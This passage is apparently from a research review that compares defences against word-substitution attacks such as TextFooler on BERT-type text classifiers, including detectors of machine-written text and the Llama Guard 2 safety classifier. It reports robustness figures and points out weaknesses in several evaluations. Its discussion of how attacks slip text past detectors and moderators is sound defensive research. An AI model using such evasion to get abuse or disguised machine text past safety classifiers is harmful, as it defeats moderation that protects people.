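Bao and colleagues found that rewriting texts with the frequency rule gave higher accuracy on both clean and attacked texts than rewriting that ignored how common words were. ADFAR also protects against attacks other than the one used in training. On MR, it kept 74.2% accuracy against PWWS and 70.4% against the genetic attack, compared with 34.2% and 21.3% for BERT alone.

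Unlike the vote, ADFAR seems to have been tested against attacks that could query the whole system, since Bao and colleagues chose the amount of rewriting to confuse the attacker's search. But TextFooler is designed for systems that always give the same answer to the same text. An informed attacker could use more queries to submit each candidate several times and average the answers. The reported tests do not include such an attacker.

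### Choosing where to train

Adversarial training can work on the numbers inside a classifier instead of on words. If *z* is a vector inside the classifier and *y* is the correct label, the training looks for parameters that minimize

the average over training texts of the largest loss(*z* + δ, *y*), for any shift δ of length at most ε.

Developers usually apply the shift to the word vectors at the input. In *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) use a statistical property of the representations to choose a different place to apply it.

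The property is intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe how the data vary at a given layer. To estimate it, they divide each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. If the intrinsic dimension is *I*, then

share of points with a ratio above μ = 1/μᴵ.

In two dimensions, a quarter of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest, compared with about one in 1,000 in ten dimensions.

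When the data occupy few of the directions available at a layer, an adversarial shift is more likely to push a text out of the region where clean texts lie. Earlier research had linked training on such outlying points to robustness. Altinisik and colleagues found that the share of available directions the data occupy (their intrinsic dimension relative to the length of the vectors) falls from layer to layer in BERT and RoBERTa. Their method, SMAAT, therefore shifts the final representation and retrains only the part of the classifier after it. This took 25% to 33% of the computing time of standard adversarial training.

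The following figures show BERT's accuracy under attack by TextFooler. FreeLB++ applies adversarial training to the word vectors, SAFER averages predictions over copies of the text with random synonyms swapped in, and RSMI combines random noise with masking. TMD moves a text's representation back towards the region of clean texts before choosing a label, so it corrects the representation instead of the words.

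| Defence | AG News | IMDb | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| SAFER | 35.5% | 39.1% | 25.8% |
| TMD | 50.0% | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 51.5% | 45.3% | 8.8% |
| RSMI | 63.2% | 56.4% | 52.3% |
| SMAAT | 72.2% | 77.9% | 77.9% |

SMAAT left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Altinisik and colleagues also tried the shift at other layers of BERT on Yelp, and accuracy under attack rose as they moved it closer to the output. This supports training late in the network, but it can't separate the effects of intrinsic dimension and depth, because intrinsic dimension falls with depth in BERT. In image models and in language models that generate text, such as Llama 2, the first layer has the lowest relative dimension, so the rule selects ordinary adversarial training.

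SMAAT's gains are surprisingly large for a method that leaves each text's representation unchanged and can alter only the boundary between the classes and the confidence scores. Moving the boundary might stop attacks that barely cross it, but Yin and colleagues found in the ADDMU experiments that TextFooler could go well past the boundary on SST-2 with almost no loss of success. Retraining may instead have made the confidence scores less useful to attacks for identifying which word swaps help. Testing SMAAT against an attack that uses only labels, or on texts that had fooled the original classifier, would help to determine which explanation is right.

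### Ensembles of different dimensions

In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) use "dimension" differently, to mean the length of the word vectors that a classifier takes as input. The classifier's developer chooses this length. They trained ten LSTM classifiers on IMDb with vectors of between 100 and 1,100 numbers, attacked each with a version of TextFooler, and tested the resulting texts on all ten.

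Each classifier was 22% to 33% accurate on texts made to fool it, but 68% to 86% accurate on texts made to fool the others. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that an attack works mainly against classifiers of the dimension it was made for. They propose an ensemble in which three or five classifiers of different dimensions vote.

The results fit a simpler explanation, that texts made to fool one classifier often fail against any other. Changing the vector length from 900 to 950 protected a classifier about as well as changing it from 100 to 1,100, which would be odd if dimension itself were responsible. The reported results do not include the control needed to separate the two explanations, a separately trained classifier with vectors of the same length.

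Voting also did not improve on using a single classifier that the attacker had not targeted. Averaged over the ten attacks, the ensembles of three and five classifiers were 77.8% and 77.1% accurate, while a single classifier was 77.1% accurate on adversarial texts made to fool a different one. The ensembles were more accurate on clean texts, at 95% and 97%, but all the IMDb figures are whole percentages, so the test may have used only about 100 texts.

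An ensemble's practical advantage is that an attacker has to fool several classifiers at once. These experiments don't measure how hard that is, because the attacks queried only single classifiers.

### Giving the classifier a measure of alteration

FGWS edits a text and compares the classifier's confidence before and after. *Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions of the text directly and gives the result to the classifier as extra input. The classifier must distinguish text written by people from text written by language models, which someone may have altered to disguise its origin.

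Perturbation-invariant feature engineering (PIFE) first converts a text to a standard form meant to undo common manipulations. It then compares the two versions by measures such as the number of changed characters, the overlap in vocabulary and the similarity in meaning. The classifier receives these measurements along with the original text. Its inputs don't indicate whether an attack took place, so it has to learn what a large difference between the versions implies about the label.

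Teja and colleagues compared PIFE with adversarial training, using ModernBERT, an updated BERT-type model from 2024. These are the shares of altered machine-written texts that each caught at a 1% false positive rate:

| Alteration | Adversarial training | PIFE |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed changes to characters | 59.3% | 91.2% |
| Mixed changes to words | 53.3% | 88.7% |
| Paraphrase | 51.2% | 85.4% |
| Mixed changes to sentences | 48.8% | 82.6% |

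This is the clearest case in which describing the alterations did better than training on them, and the strict limit on false alarms makes the comparison more useful than most. But the dataset has only 1,087 human texts and the test set is a tenth of the data, so a 1% false positive rate allows about one false alarm.

It is also hard to see why converting a fluent paraphrase to standard form would reveal that it was a paraphrase. For adversarial training, Teja and colleagues added altered machine texts but no altered human ones. If they trained PIFE on the same mixture, it could learn to treat any sign of alteration as evidence of a machine author, and so could wrongly flag a person who makes many typing errors. They also say that PIFE still needs testing against attackers who search for texts with small discrepancies.

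### Defences that need no description of attacks

General robust training makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes without using information about what adversarial texts have in common. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared such defences under the same limits on the attacker. An attacker could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item or 10% of those in an IMDb review, choose from at most 50 synonyms per word, and query the classifier at most 50 times per word of text.

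Two of the defences, SAFER and RanMASK, come from work on certified robustness, which seeks a proof that no permitted combination of changes can alter the label of a given text. They base the proof on how the classifier labels many random copies, which SAFER makes with synonyms and RanMASK with masks. Such a proof would hold against an informed attacker too, which no detection rate can promise. But SAFER's proof covers only swaps from the defender's own synonym list, and a real attacker can use another. Li and colleagues gave the two sides different lists and measured accuracy under attack, not how many texts had a proof. They used BERT throughout:

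| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDb, clean | IMDb, TextFooler | IMDb, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 27.2% | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Attacked texts in training | 94.4% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 91.9% | 19.0% | 7.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 43.9% | 93.0% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 45.3% | 39.9% |
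| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 91.5% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 49.5% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |

FreeLB shifts the word vectors in whatever direction most increases the classifier's loss, but limits the shift to a small distance. Li and colleagues removed that limit and took more steps. The resulting method, FreeLB++, was the best defence in three of these four attack columns. It also slightly raised clean accuracy, so robust training does not always lower it.

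Small experimental choices changed the results as much as the choice of defence did. On AG News, SAFER's accuracy against TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the logits of its copies and 78.6% when it counted their votes. The vote count changes only when a copy's label changes, so TextFooler gets little information about which swaps weaken the prediction. Li and colleagues suspect that vote counting hinders the search more than it protects the classifier, and they recommend averaging logits in comparisons. With averaged logits, giving SAFER the attacker's synonym list raised its accuracy from 31.8% to 46.6%.

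Both effects matter for the defences described earlier. Bao and colleagues report 88.1% accuracy for SAFER against TextFooler on IMDb, just below ADFAR's 89.2%, while Li and colleagues report 39.5% for SAFER. ADFAR's high scores may therefore depend heavily on the test conditions. Hauser and colleagues chose their training words using the same word vectors and minimum similarity as TextFooler, which gave their classifier an advantage similar to sharing the synonym list. Altinisik and colleagues' FreeLB++ figures for TextFooler on AG News and IMDb are identical to Li and colleagues', although the two papers' figures for undefended BERT differ, so SMAAT's lead over FreeLB++ may come partly from comparing results from two different experiments.

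Hauser and colleagues come closest to directly comparing adversarial training with altering the training texts. On AG News, adversarial training that generated new attacks during training cut TextFooler's success rate to 34.5%, compared with 52.4% for the altered texts, but it lowered clean accuracy to 92.8% and took 160 hours instead of five and a half. On Yelp, TextFooler succeeded 29.8% of the time with the altered texts and 59.5% with adversarial training, though the researchers stopped adversarial training there before it had finished improving. Adding a fixed collection of 179,335 attacked Yelp reviews to the training data did not help.

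Knowing how attacks choose words saved much computing time but did not consistently improve robustness. ADFAR identified suspicious texts and so avoided rewriting most clean ones. Robust training cannot be selective in this way because it changes the classifier for every input. FGWS has the further advantage of working with classifiers that cannot be retrained. None of these experiments shows that using a statistical description makes a classifier harder to fool than the best general training does when the attacker can query the finished system and both sides work under the same limits.

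In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) defended classifiers by disabling some of their attention heads, the components that let a model combine information from different words. They switched off one head at a time to find those whose removal corrected the labels of adversarial texts, then disabled the heads that contributed most to the errors, without retraining. This matched or beat adversarial training on Jigsaw, a set of Wikipedia comments, but adding altered texts to the training data worked better on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups.

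The study includes Llama Guard 2, a large language model with eight billion parameters that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Disabling one of its 1,024 heads raised the model's accuracy on adversarial ToxiGen texts by 37.3 points.

The largest gain, 70.4 points for RoBERTa on Jigsaw, is less impressive than it looks. Only 583 of the 7,400 attacked comments were toxic, so at least 76% of the 2,415 successful attacks must have made a harmless comment look toxic. The disabled head helps RoBERTa recognize toxicity, so without it the classifier calls fewer comments toxic. This corrects these errors whether or not the classifier resists attacks better. On a clean test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, disabling the head lowered accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3%. The change could also make it easier for an attacker to get abuse past a moderator by disguising toxic comments as harmless.
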